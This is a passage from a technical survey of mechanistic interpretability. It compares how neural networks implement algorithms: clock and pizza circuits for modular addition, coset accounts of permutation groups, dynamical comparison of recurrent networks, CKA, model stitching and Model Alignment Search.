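The network therefore follows the steps of the pizza algorithm but produces roughly the scores of the clock algorithm. Someone who looked only at the scores would mistakenly conclude that it uses the clock algorithm.

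### From a torus to a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to be a counterexample to universality, since small changes in design led to different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes this. The paper models each unit in the first nonlinear layer as adding a wave in a to a wave in b, before the ReLU:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ = ψ in every unit, the layer's sums depend on only two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the possible values lie in a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the sums depend on all four coordinates of E(a) and E(b), and the possible values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input. Neither case produces the clock's circle, because these units never multiply a wave in a by a wave in b.

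To find out which case occurs, the researchers compared four designs: the two kinds of transformer, a network without attention that adds the embeddings, and one that receives them side by side. In the first three, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in the sums for one frequency, as expected for a disc. In the fourth, four directions each explained about a quarter of the variation. One of the networks with a disc was a clock that Zhong and colleagues had published.

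The researchers then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. By their distance measure, the distributions for the two kinds of transformer were less than 0.04 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from the distribution for the network that receives the embeddings side by side.

The paper concludes that the clock doesn't arise naturally and that both kinds of transformer run the same algorithm. The first claim seems better supported than the second. In the paper's appendix, the two kinds of transformer differ by 0.775 in gradient symmetricity, although neither of the older measures separates every pair of networks. Some units in the ordinary transformer also contained a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication. The ordinary transformers seem to be mostly pizza-like, with some contribution from attention.

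The paper proposes that all four designs approximate a single map from the torus to a circle. If E(a) = (x₁, x₂) and E(b) = (x₃, x₄), the map is

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

These are the formulas in the clock's second step. They describe what each frequency computes overall, but the networks differ in how they compute it.

The route through the disc adds the coordinates of a and b, which loses their order. Addition doesn't need the order, but the route also sends all opposite pairs to the centre, so it can't distinguish 3 + 9 from 4 + 10, which have different answers. The route through the torus avoids both losses and doesn't need attention to perform multiplication. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU units with independent phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

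Suppose a high-level causal model has separate variables for the positions of a and b after the first layer's sums. A torus network can implement this model, but a disc network can't, because its sums all stay the same when a and b are swapped. If the model keeps only the angle of a + b for each circle, both networks can implement it approximately.

### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that leaves out even more detail, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list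 is a coset, a set of numbers separated by a fixed step.

This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle of some frequency. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues mainly used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table shows which numbers are within two steps of the correct answer c on each circle.

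| Frequency | Step between neighbours | Numbers within two steps of c |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | c, c ± 7, c ± 14 |
| 3 | 20 | c, c ± 20, c ± 19 |
| 44 | 4 | c, c ± 4, c ± 8 |

Only c is in all three sets. The cut-off in a trained network is more gradual. Its units can be active over about half the circle, and the last layer adds up stronger and weaker contributions to each answer, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

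McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for one answer to score clearly above the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found roughly this growth in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention. When they replaced units with fitted waves, the networks kept perfect accuracy in many training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the replacements had to include waves in a + b. With a modulus of 66, which has several factors, the networks more often used frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

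The account makes a substantive claim, because the networks could have produced the right answers without approximate cosets, for example by using a lookup table. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings are an exception to the logarithmic growth. They use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers.

Other parts of the account follow almost automatically from its definitions. One example is the theorem that first-layer units are active only on approximate cosets, which is nearly true by definition once we know that the units compute waves. McCracken and colleagues attribute the shortness of the proof to their choice of definition.

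The account also covers noticeably different networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealized networks, one with cosine waves, one with square waves, and one that reads inputs with square waves and writes outputs with cosines. All three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of units goes to infinity. A square wave can be positive on the same half of a circle as a cosine, so approximate cosets don't distinguish the three.

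McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. Yet in an appendix they place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes. If that were right, their result wouldn't show that the networks share an algorithm. It seems more accurate to call their account a very coarse description at the algorithmic level, because it rules out some ways of computing the function.

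### Permutations and other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined and undone according to certain rules. Another group is S5, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, a different sense of the word from a network's pattern of activations. The algorithm multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock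 is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and found signs of this algorithm in all of them. But across 50 training runs on S5, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for the weak form of universality, in which models share underlying principles, and against the strong form, in which they also share specific features and circuits.

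In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup for S5 and the larger group S6 and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1. Instead, the units tracked cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5.

Suppose a unit checks whether two rearrangements, applied in turn, send object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement puts object 1 in one of five places, and the second moves whatever is in one of those places to place 5. The unit gives each place a different number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) and subtracts the second rearrangement's number from the first's. The result is zero exactly when the two places are the same, which means object 1 ends up in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object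 and place, identify the combined rearrangement.

A ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to handle those. Together the two units compute an absolute value. This led to the prediction that replacing every ReLU with an absolute value should improve the network. In 128 networks trained on S5, the replacement reduced the average loss, a measure of error, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't predict this improvement. Reversing the sign of only one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%.

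Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. In the simplest case, their scores differ only by a constant. Under the coset account, the network scores c by counting how many of the five objects c and the correct answer send to the same place. For one common representation of S5, the trace is this count minus 1. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in their main network's scores, but a network that counted cosets could produce the same result.

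The choice between the accounts affects which networks count as the same. Stander and colleagues describe circuits based on the symmetries of a pentagon, which appeared with one representation in some runs and a different one in the rest. These are different circuits under the matrix account but the same under the coset account. The coset account can also separate circuits that the matrix account treats as the same, because S5 has 156 subgroups to form cosets from but only seven basic representations.

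Later researchers have tried to reconcile the accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe a further kind of circuit and use compact proofs, which derive guarantees about a network's performance from an explanation of how it works. Yip and colleagues used the same approach for pizzas. Such proofs offer a way to compare rival explanations without relying on which one seems more natural. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their evidence comes from their own work on modular addition and Stander and colleagues' results on permutations, and they didn't study the groups in between.

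### Discovery or coarser description

The verdict on each pair of networks depends on how much detail we keep.

| Pair | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two pizza networks with different frequencies | The pizza's steps on each circle | Which sums are hard on each circle |
| Transformers with constant and ordinary attention | Mostly a disc in the first layer | How evenly the scores respond to a and b |
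| Networks that add embeddings or receive them side by side | The map from torus to circle | Whether the first layer keeps a and b apart |
| Two S5 networks that use different subgroups | The use of cosets | Which cosets they track |
| A modular-addition network and an S5 network | Exact or approximate cosets | The function they compute |

The last pair doesn't compute the same function. Their shared description is a template that doesn't specify the task, just as mergesort can sort numbers or words.

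Part of the unification is a discovery. Zhong and colleagues made a claim about what happens inside ordinary transformers, and the disc in their published clock network is evidence against it at the same level of detail. The approximate remainder theorem, by contrast, describes clocks, pizzas and torus networks in the same terms by leaving out what distinguishes them. The finer differences may still exist, and inferring from the theorem that they don't would be the change of grain that Bechtel and Mundale warned about.

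An intervention can show what the coarser description leaves out. In an ideal clock and an ideal pizza with p = 59 and the same frequencies, including k = 1, we replace the result for the k = 1 circle with its result from another run, in which a and b differ by 29. In the clock, this circle then contributes at full strength towards the other run's sum. In the pizza, it contributes at only 3% of full strength, so the other circles determine the answer almost alone. A causal model that records only the angle of a + b on each circle therefore predicts the effect correctly for the clock but not for the pizza.

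Trained pizza networks may be closer to the clock than the ideal pizza is, because the doubled frequencies that Yip and colleagues found strengthen the vote where the ideal pizza's is weakest. If these frequencies make the vote's strength nearly constant, the coarser model will also correctly predict most interventions on these networks, as long as we copy the doubled frequencies with the main one. Researchers can choose to describe each circle as a vote for a + b, but they need experiments to find out how well that description predicts a particular network's behaviour.

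## Recurrent networks compared by their dynamics

The networks for modular addition receive both numbers at once. A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a state, the list of its units' activations, which it updates at every step. If h is the state and x the input, the update is

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

with the same rule F each time. Network A works like this, with the running parity as its state. Because the rule never changes, researchers can treat a recurrent network as a dynamical system and compare two networks by how their states move.

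### Fixed points

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged as long as the input stays constant, which makes it a good place to store a memory. Suppose a network P has a single unit and has to remember whether the last pulse it received was +1 or −1. Between pulses the input is 0. The rule

h ← tanh(2h + 3x)

does this, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With x = 0, P has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. After a pulse of +1 the state settles at 0.96, and a pulse of −1 moves it to −0.96.

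Close to a fixed point h*, we can replace F with a linear approximation:

hₜ − h* ≈ J · (hₜ₋₁ − h*).

The Jacobian, J, holds the slopes of F at that point. For P it is a single number. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0017 in one step and the memory is stable. At 0 it is 2, so errors double. In a larger network, J is a matrix whose eigenvalues describe the motion in different directions. Errors shrink if the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 lets the network hold any value along a line, such as a running total, and complex eigenvalues make the state rotate.

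*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes how to find fixed points in a large network by searching numerically for states h that minimise ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², half the squared change in one step. Researchers usually also count states as fixed points if they change very slowly compared with the task.

### Topological conjugacy

Two systems with rules F and G are topologically conjugate if a continuous, invertible relabelling Φ of their states satisfies

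Φ(F(h)) = G(Φ(h)).

Updating the state and then relabelling it gives the same result as relabelling it and then updating. Network Q has two units, u and v. It computes t = tanh(2u + 3x), then sets u to t and v to t². The relabelling Φ(h) = (h, h²) maps P's motion onto Q's for every input. With no pulses and starting at 0.1, the two networks move as follows.

| Step | P: h | Q: u, v |
|---|---|---|
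| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38, 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.64, 0.40 |
| much later | 0.96 | 0.96, 0.92 |

P's three fixed points lie on a line and Q's form a triangle. No rotation or stretching turns the line into the triangle, but both networks store the pulse in the same way. The match covers only the states of Q with v = u², which Q always reaches after one step. Networks of different sizes usually need a restriction like this, because an invertible relabelling can't match all the states of one with all the states of the other.

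Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, treat conjugacy as a precise version of the idea that two systems perform the same computation. Conjugacy is transitive, so it avoids the sorites paradox. It is also stricter than causal abstraction in one way, because it requires a relabelling that can be inverted. Networks A and C aren't conjugate, because C's counts 0 and 2 both correspond to A's parity 0.

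Conjugacy is very loose in other ways. The relabelling Φ(x) = x³ makes a system that halves its state at each step conjugate to one that divides it by 8, since (x/2)³ = x³/8. After ten steps, the first has shrunk its state by a factor of about a thousand and the second by about a billion. For linear systems in continuous time, *Theory IIIb* (2018) notes that only the numbers of growing and shrinking directions have to agree, so a memory that fades in a second can be conjugate to one that lasts an hour. Requiring Φ and its inverse to be differentiable rules out x³ and forces the rates at the fixed points to match.

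Conjugacy can also separate systems that are almost identical. *DFORM* (2024) mentions systems on either side of a bifurcation, a point where a small change in a parameter creates or destroys fixed points. For example, tanh(0.99h) and tanh(1.01h) never differ by more than 0.01, which nobody would notice on a short task. But the first has one fixed point and the second has three, so they aren't conjugate.

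Finally, conjugacy treats each update as a single step, as Gurevich's behavioural equivalence does. A could update its parity using either of the earlier two-unit networks that check whether two bits differ, and the two versions of A would be conjugate.

### Thousands of networks on the same tasks

A conjugacy maps fixed points to fixed points, a standard theorem that *A Note On Topological Conjugacy For Perpetual Points* (2015) restates. Systems with different numbers of fixed points therefore can't be conjugate, but systems with the same number aren't always conjugate either. For example, rotations of the plane by a quarter turn and by a third of a turn each fix only the centre, but they aren't conjugate because other points return to where they started after four steps under the first and three under the second.

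Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared the fixed points of recurrent networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size, penalty on large weights and random seed.

The first task was a three-bit version of P's, with three separate channels to remember. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state to the correct corner. To compare networks, the researchers started each network 100 times near every fixed point, recorded where it went, and turned the results into a graph of transitions. The graphs were very similar across architectures. When they compared the geometry of the activations instead,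 the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

On the second task, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, and the state rotated around it at roughly the right speed. The third task was to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals. All architectures used an approximate line of fixed points, but its arrangement varied with the activation function. The simplest architecture kept the total in a single direction, while gated architectures, which control how much of the state gets overwritten, spread it over several. A causal model with one variable for the total could describe both, so the number of directions looks more like a difference in implementation than in algorithm.

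*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* overstates the study's evidence when it summarises it as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. Similar graphs don't establish conjugacy, and on the three-bit task Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were under 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to work differently.

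### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the update rule, which researchers don't have for brains. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues proposed a method in *Beyond Geometry* (2023) that needs only recorded activity. They called it dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, which is unrelated to the alignment method DAS. It has four steps:

1. Record the states of both networks over time.
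2. Join each state to several earlier ones to form a longer list of numbers. Nonlinear motion is often close to linear in this longer description.
3. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next list from the current one. Call the matrices A₁ and A₂.
4. Rotate or reflect one description to bring the matrices as close together as possible. The distance is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.

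On 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory task, the DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier could barely guess a network's architecture from them, though it guessed well from the geometry of the networks' activity. A second test used three systems that make decisions from noisy evidence. One settles into either of two states, another holds a running total along a line, and the third keeps a total that decays over time. The inputs were chosen to make the systems' average trajectories indistinguishable, but DSA still separated the systems almost perfectly, because random noise in single trials shows how each system responds to a disturbance.

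The last two tests on network activity used a ring attractor, which stores a direction as a position on a ring of states. Warping the ring barely changed the distance, which stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. In the second test, Ostrow and colleagues compared a ring cut open into a line with versions whose ends were closer together. The distance stayed near 0 until the ring had almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2.

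Godara and colleagues showed that DSA can wrongly separate conjugate systems and wrongly match systems that are not conjugate, although the results above suggest that it detects conjugacy. The first error can occur because step 4 allows only rotations and reflections, while relabelling may change the matrices in other ways. When Godara and colleagues relabelled a system that moves towards a fixed point, the distance (scaled for the size of the matrices) rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, even though the dynamics were the same.

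Even with perfect data, DSA can make the opposite error and match two systems that aren't conjugate. A system that shifts an endless sequence of 0s and 1s by one place has two fixed points, the sequence of all 0s and the sequence of all 1s. The same system with three symbols has three fixed points, so the two systems aren't conjugate. But the infinite matrices that DSA approximates for them are identical after a suitable rotation.

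Godara and colleagues propose restricting C to matrices that come from an actual relabelling of states. Their version kept the distance below about 0.08 in the test where DSA failed. However, the researcher has to supply a family of possible relabellings, and in their tests the family always contained the right one. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, instead learn a smooth invertible map from one model's motion to the other's.

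Such flexible maps are less of a problem here than in causal tests, where unrestricted maps let almost any network match any algorithm. Here a single relabelling has to work for every state at every step, and no continuous invertible map can turn two fixed points into three. A difference in the inputs to two networks can also show up in DSA as a difference between the networks themselves. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of DSA that separates these two kinds of difference.

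### What makes solutions vary

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to find out what makes separate training runs produce similar networks. They measured differences in dynamics with DSA, and differences in weights after reordering the units to match as well as possible. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those in training. The table shows how the variation changed as each factor increased.

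| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task | less | more | less |
| Feature learning | less | more | more |
| Size of the network | less | less | less |
| Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights | less | less | less |

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's internal features, instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The researchers held it constant when they varied network size. A harder task presumably leaves fewer ways to solve it, so the dynamics become more similar even as the weights become less similar. In the second row, networks with more similar dynamics on the training task behaved less alike on longer trials, so similar dynamics in training don't guarantee similar behavior under other conditions. The dynamics column is also subject to DSA's weaknesses.

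Agreement between networks may result as much from training as from the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks to keep a running total of one of two signals, and all 40 used lines of fixed points. They then trained more networks with a penalty that applied when a linear map could predict an ordinary network's activity from theirs. These networks also solved the task, but with oscillations. On the three-bit memory task, networks trained with the penalty kept their memories without stable fixed points. Networks can therefore do these tasks without the shared structure that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found.

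*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, examines what selects one solution over another. A linear network receives a number and must output it after a delay. Keeping the weights small favours a solution in which activity persists along a single direction. Keeping the total activity low favours something like a relay, which passes the signal through many directions and amplifies it in time for the output. The relay is more sensitive to noise.

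Most people would call persistence and relaying different methods. But if the persistent activity decays at all, both networks have a single stable fixed point at zero. If they also have equal numbers of units, their motion between input and output is topologically conjugate, by the rule for linear systems above. The networks can therefore be distinguished by their rates and the directions they use for input and output, but not by counting fixed points or testing for conjugacy.

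Ordinary training doesn't always produce the same internal structure either. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several structures. The group of units for one rhythm stayed fairly independent in most runs, while the relations among the other three groups varied.

### Extracting a finite automaton

If the inputs are symbols, we can describe a recurrent network as a finite-state automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) does this for a 100-unit network that learned parity from all bit strings of up to ten bits. Two strings count as leading to the same state if the strings produce the same activations. Early in training, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string. States then merged until their number was finite, and at that point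 the network began to answer correctly on strings of any length tested.

The final automaton still had far more than the two states that parity requires. Minimisation, the usual last step of extraction, merges two states whenever no further input could make their outputs differ, and it reduced the automaton to two states.

For example, suppose a version of network B reads a stream of bits in pairs. It stores the parity of the complete pairs and, halfway through a pair, the unpaired bit. The parity can be 0 or 1, and the unpaired bit can be 0, 1 or absent, which gives six states. After 1,0,1 the network stores a parity of 1 and an unpaired 1. After 0,0,0 it stores a parity of 0 and an unpaired 0. In both states the number of 1s so far is even, and any further input produces the same outputs from either state, so minimisation merges them. It reduces the six states to "even" and "odd", the two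 states of the automaton for A.

Every function on strings that a finite automaton can compute has exactly one minimal automaton, apart from the names of its states. If the automata extracted from two networks are accurate, they reduce to the same minimal automaton exactly when the networks compute the same function on all strings. Comparing minimal automata therefore tests extensional equivalence, as bisimilarity does, even though the automata are extracted from the networks' internal states.

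Automaton extraction is often inaccurate because activations are rarely identical and researchers have to group similar ones into clusters. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) reports that extraction gave a stable automaton in eight of ten cases for one architecture, but in only five of ten for ordinary recurrent networks. Networks whose training stopped soon after they reached perfect accuracy gave unstable automata, so a network that makes no errors in tests may still lack clear states.

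The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) avoids clustering by running the network on chosen strings. It never returns an automaton more complicated than the network's function requires, so it would also give A and the pairing network the same two states. It failed on one network, producing a 134-state automaton that predicted the network's outputs hardly better than chance.

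We could compare the automata before minimising them. This would distinguish A from the pairing network, but it would also distinguish networks that differ only in redundant states. van Rossem and Saxe expect such states to remain after training, because states reached by short strings tend not to merge, and they describe the results as different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. The pairing network's extra states, by contrast, record a bit that the network will use later, but the transition diagram doesn't show this. An interchange intervention could reveal it by replacing the waiting bit while leaving the stored parity unchanged, but the researcher would first have to propose a causal model with separate variables for the bit and the parity.

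## Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

To test two networks against the same causal model, a researcher first has to think of the model, and for many tasks nobody has a good candidate. Several methods avoid this step by comparing the networks directly. Some compare how the networks represent the same inputs, and others check whether one network can use the other's activations.

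### Similar representations

The simplest method is to run both networks on the same inputs and use linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs each network treats as similar. Let X hold the activations of one network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. The matrix XXᵀ then has an entry for every pair of inputs, which is large if the network represents them similarly. If Y holds the other network's activations,

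CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The two networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating the activations doesn't change the score. Tensor similarity uses the same formula on weights.

However, the CKA score depends heavily on how a network stores a value. After two bits, the parity network A holds 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, while the counting network C holds 0, 1, 1 and 2. These values are uncorrelated, so the CKA is 0, even though A and C share a causal model that tracks the running parity. If C still counts but has a separate unit for each possible count, the CKA rises to 0.83.

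Changing the weights can change the score even when the network still computes the same function. The small network that checks whether two bits differ has the hidden units max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). If we rescale the first unit by a factor of 3, the CKA between the old and new versions is only 0.81. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that rescaling, duplicating or adding redundant features can change CKA, and that removing these freedoms restores agreement between networks that match in the paper's weaker sense.

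Two networks can have a CKA of 1 between their hidden layers and still compute different functions. For example, both networks might take two bits, x1 and x2, and have the hidden units max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). One network could use these units to compute whether the bits differ, while the other uses them to compute whether both bits are 1.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this separation of function and representation in linear networks, which multiply the input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still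 solved its task. Similarly, they made the activations of a ReLU network that recognized handwritten digits resemble a picture of two elephants on 1,024 training images, without changing its answers on the training set.

They then tested how this freedom affects the usual measures. How well one linear network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had found, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. Solutions that keep the weights small, or the hidden activations and output weights small, are an exception. For each of these two kinds, the training data alone determine which inputs the network represents as similar.

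Solutions with small hidden activations and output weights are also the most robust to random noise in the weights. Selecting for robustness to noisy inputs or good performance on new data doesn't favour them. Braun and colleagues therefore suggest that separately trained networks may have similar representations because of a pressure towards robust or small weights, not just because they compute the same function.

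This is a problem for anyone who uses CKA to compare functions, but it is less informative about algorithms. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ invertibly relabels the hidden values, and few people would call the result a new algorithm. For comparing algorithms, CKA is too strict in such cases and too lenient when two networks use the same hidden layer differently.

CKA is also hard to measure accurately. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the score depends on the ratio of features to samples and can show similarity that isn't there. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that does.

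### Stitching one network to another

CKA doesn't measure what a network does with its activations. Model stitching tests this by joining the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. A small trainable layer between them, the stitch, translates the sender's activations. The researcher trains only the stitch and compares the combined network's accuracy with the receiver's own. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that image networks with the same architecture but different starting weights can often be joined by a linear stitch (plus a constant) with little loss of accuracy. Some successful stitches joined layers whose CKA scores differed.

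But stitching can also work when it shouldn't. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that late layers of a sender could feed much earlier layers of a receiver with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing different activations that led to the same answers, rather than reproducing the receiver's usual activations.

The parity networks show how this can happen. Suppose A has finished and holds the parity p of all four bits, while B, the tree of pairs, is about to compare the parity of the first pair with that of the second. A linear stitch can give B the values p and 0. B's comparison of these values outputs p, so the combined network is right on all sixteen inputs. But A never computed the parity of the second pair, and the 0 that B receives in its place is wrong for half of the inputs.

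Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced more extreme cases with handwritten digits. They trained a receiver on greyscale digits, which it recognized with 99.0% accuracy. They trained the sender on plain coloured squares, with one colour for each of ten classes. When they stitched the two together and tested them on coloured squares, accuracy was 100% at every layer they tried. The sender couldn't have been passing on information about the shapes of digits, since its images contained none.

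Smith and colleagues even replaced the sender with random noise grouped into ten clusters and still got a successful stitch. In both cases the sender's side had already separated the ten classes, so the stitch only had to match each class to activations that made the receiver give the right label. They conclude that successful stitching doesn't show that two networks capture the same information. A failure is also hard to interpret, because training may not have found a good stitch.

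One remedy is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations on the same input, rather than to get the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines this approach because stitches trained on the task can produce activations far outside the receiver's normal range. This approach would expose the false match between A and B, since no function of p can recover the parities of both pairs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to testing only the forward direction, from the stitched activations to the output. Two networks can pass this test even if they differ in which inputs they map to the same activations.

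### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns a rotation to find an algorithm's variables in a network. Model Alignment Search, or MAS, learns a rotation for each network and uses some of the rotated coordinates as a shared part. It then copies the shared part from a run of one network into a run of the other:

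h = Q₁⁻¹[(1 − P)·Q₁·h₁ + P·Q₂·h₂].

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two networks on different inputs, Q₁ and Q₂ are the rotations (which may also rescale), and P keeps the shared coordinates. If the shared part contains everything that affects behaviour, network 1 should continue as network 2 would have. MAS repeats the test in the opposite direction and within each network. The score is the lowest interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) in any direction.

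These extra tests catch the false match between A and B. Copying B's state into A fails because no weighted sum of the two pair parities separates strings with an even number of ones from strings with an odd number.

Grant's main experiments used a counting task in which the network reads between 1 and 20 symbols, then a signal, and has to produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. Recurrent networks from different training runs could exchange their states successfully. Between two of them, a stitch worked almost perfectly even when it passed only two dimensions, while MAS needed about four. A stitch replaces the receiver's whole state, so it needs only one workable state for each behaviour. MAS replaces only the shared part, which must then work alongside whatever is in the rest of the state.

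Transformers performed the same task, but MAS found little that they could exchange with the recurrent networks. This is because, as earlier work had shown, the recurrent networks keep a running count, while the transformers work out the number again from the earlier symbols at each step. Overwriting the number at one position in a transformer therefore doesn't affect later steps. CKA did not reveal this difference and, in Grant's view, may have overstated the similarity. The networks do seem to use different algorithms, and MAS detected the difference without a description of either one.

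MAS can also compare a particular variable, but the researcher then has to name it. Grant did this with recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks, such as producing the number of symbols modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of 3. DAS found a number variable in each network, but the variables weren't fully interchangeable between tasks. Another experiment compared language models fine-tuned on toxic or harmless text. Toxic models exchanged activations more successfully with each other than with harmless models, but harmless models did about equally well with both. MAS shares some weaknesses of DAS, and Grant notes that it can't guarantee the copied part contains only activity the networks use.

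### Equivalence of all implementations

Sun and Toneva define interpretive equivalence as a relation between two interpretations that holds when every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list every implementation, they generate a few variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm. If the variants of one network are no more similar to each other than to the variants of the other network, the two networks probably share an interpretation.

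Their algorithm, Congruity, works as follows:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. Call them N₁ and N₁* for network 1, and N₂ and N₂* for network 2.
2. Record the activations of the variants and measure the distance between each pair. The distance is the error that remains after the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, in whichever direction the error is larger.
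3. Check whether N₁ is at least as close to N₁* as to N₂.
4. Check whether N₂ is at least as close to N₂* as to N₁.
5. Repeat many times. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which the answer in step 3 is yes, and p₂ the share in which the answer in step 4 is yes. The score is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each answer is yes about half the time, so the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own kind, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0.

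Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task for which they knew the algorithms. A network receives ten numbers from 1 to 10 and has to decide whether each appears exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand:

| Method | Type | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting | Sort, subtract neighbours, check that the differences are equal |
| 2 | Sorting | Sort in descending order, add each number's position, check that the results are equal |
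| 3 | Sorting | Sort, interleave with the reversed list, add neighbours, check that the sums are equal |
| 4 | Sorting | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Counting | Look for two equal numbers, add neighbours, compare the sums |
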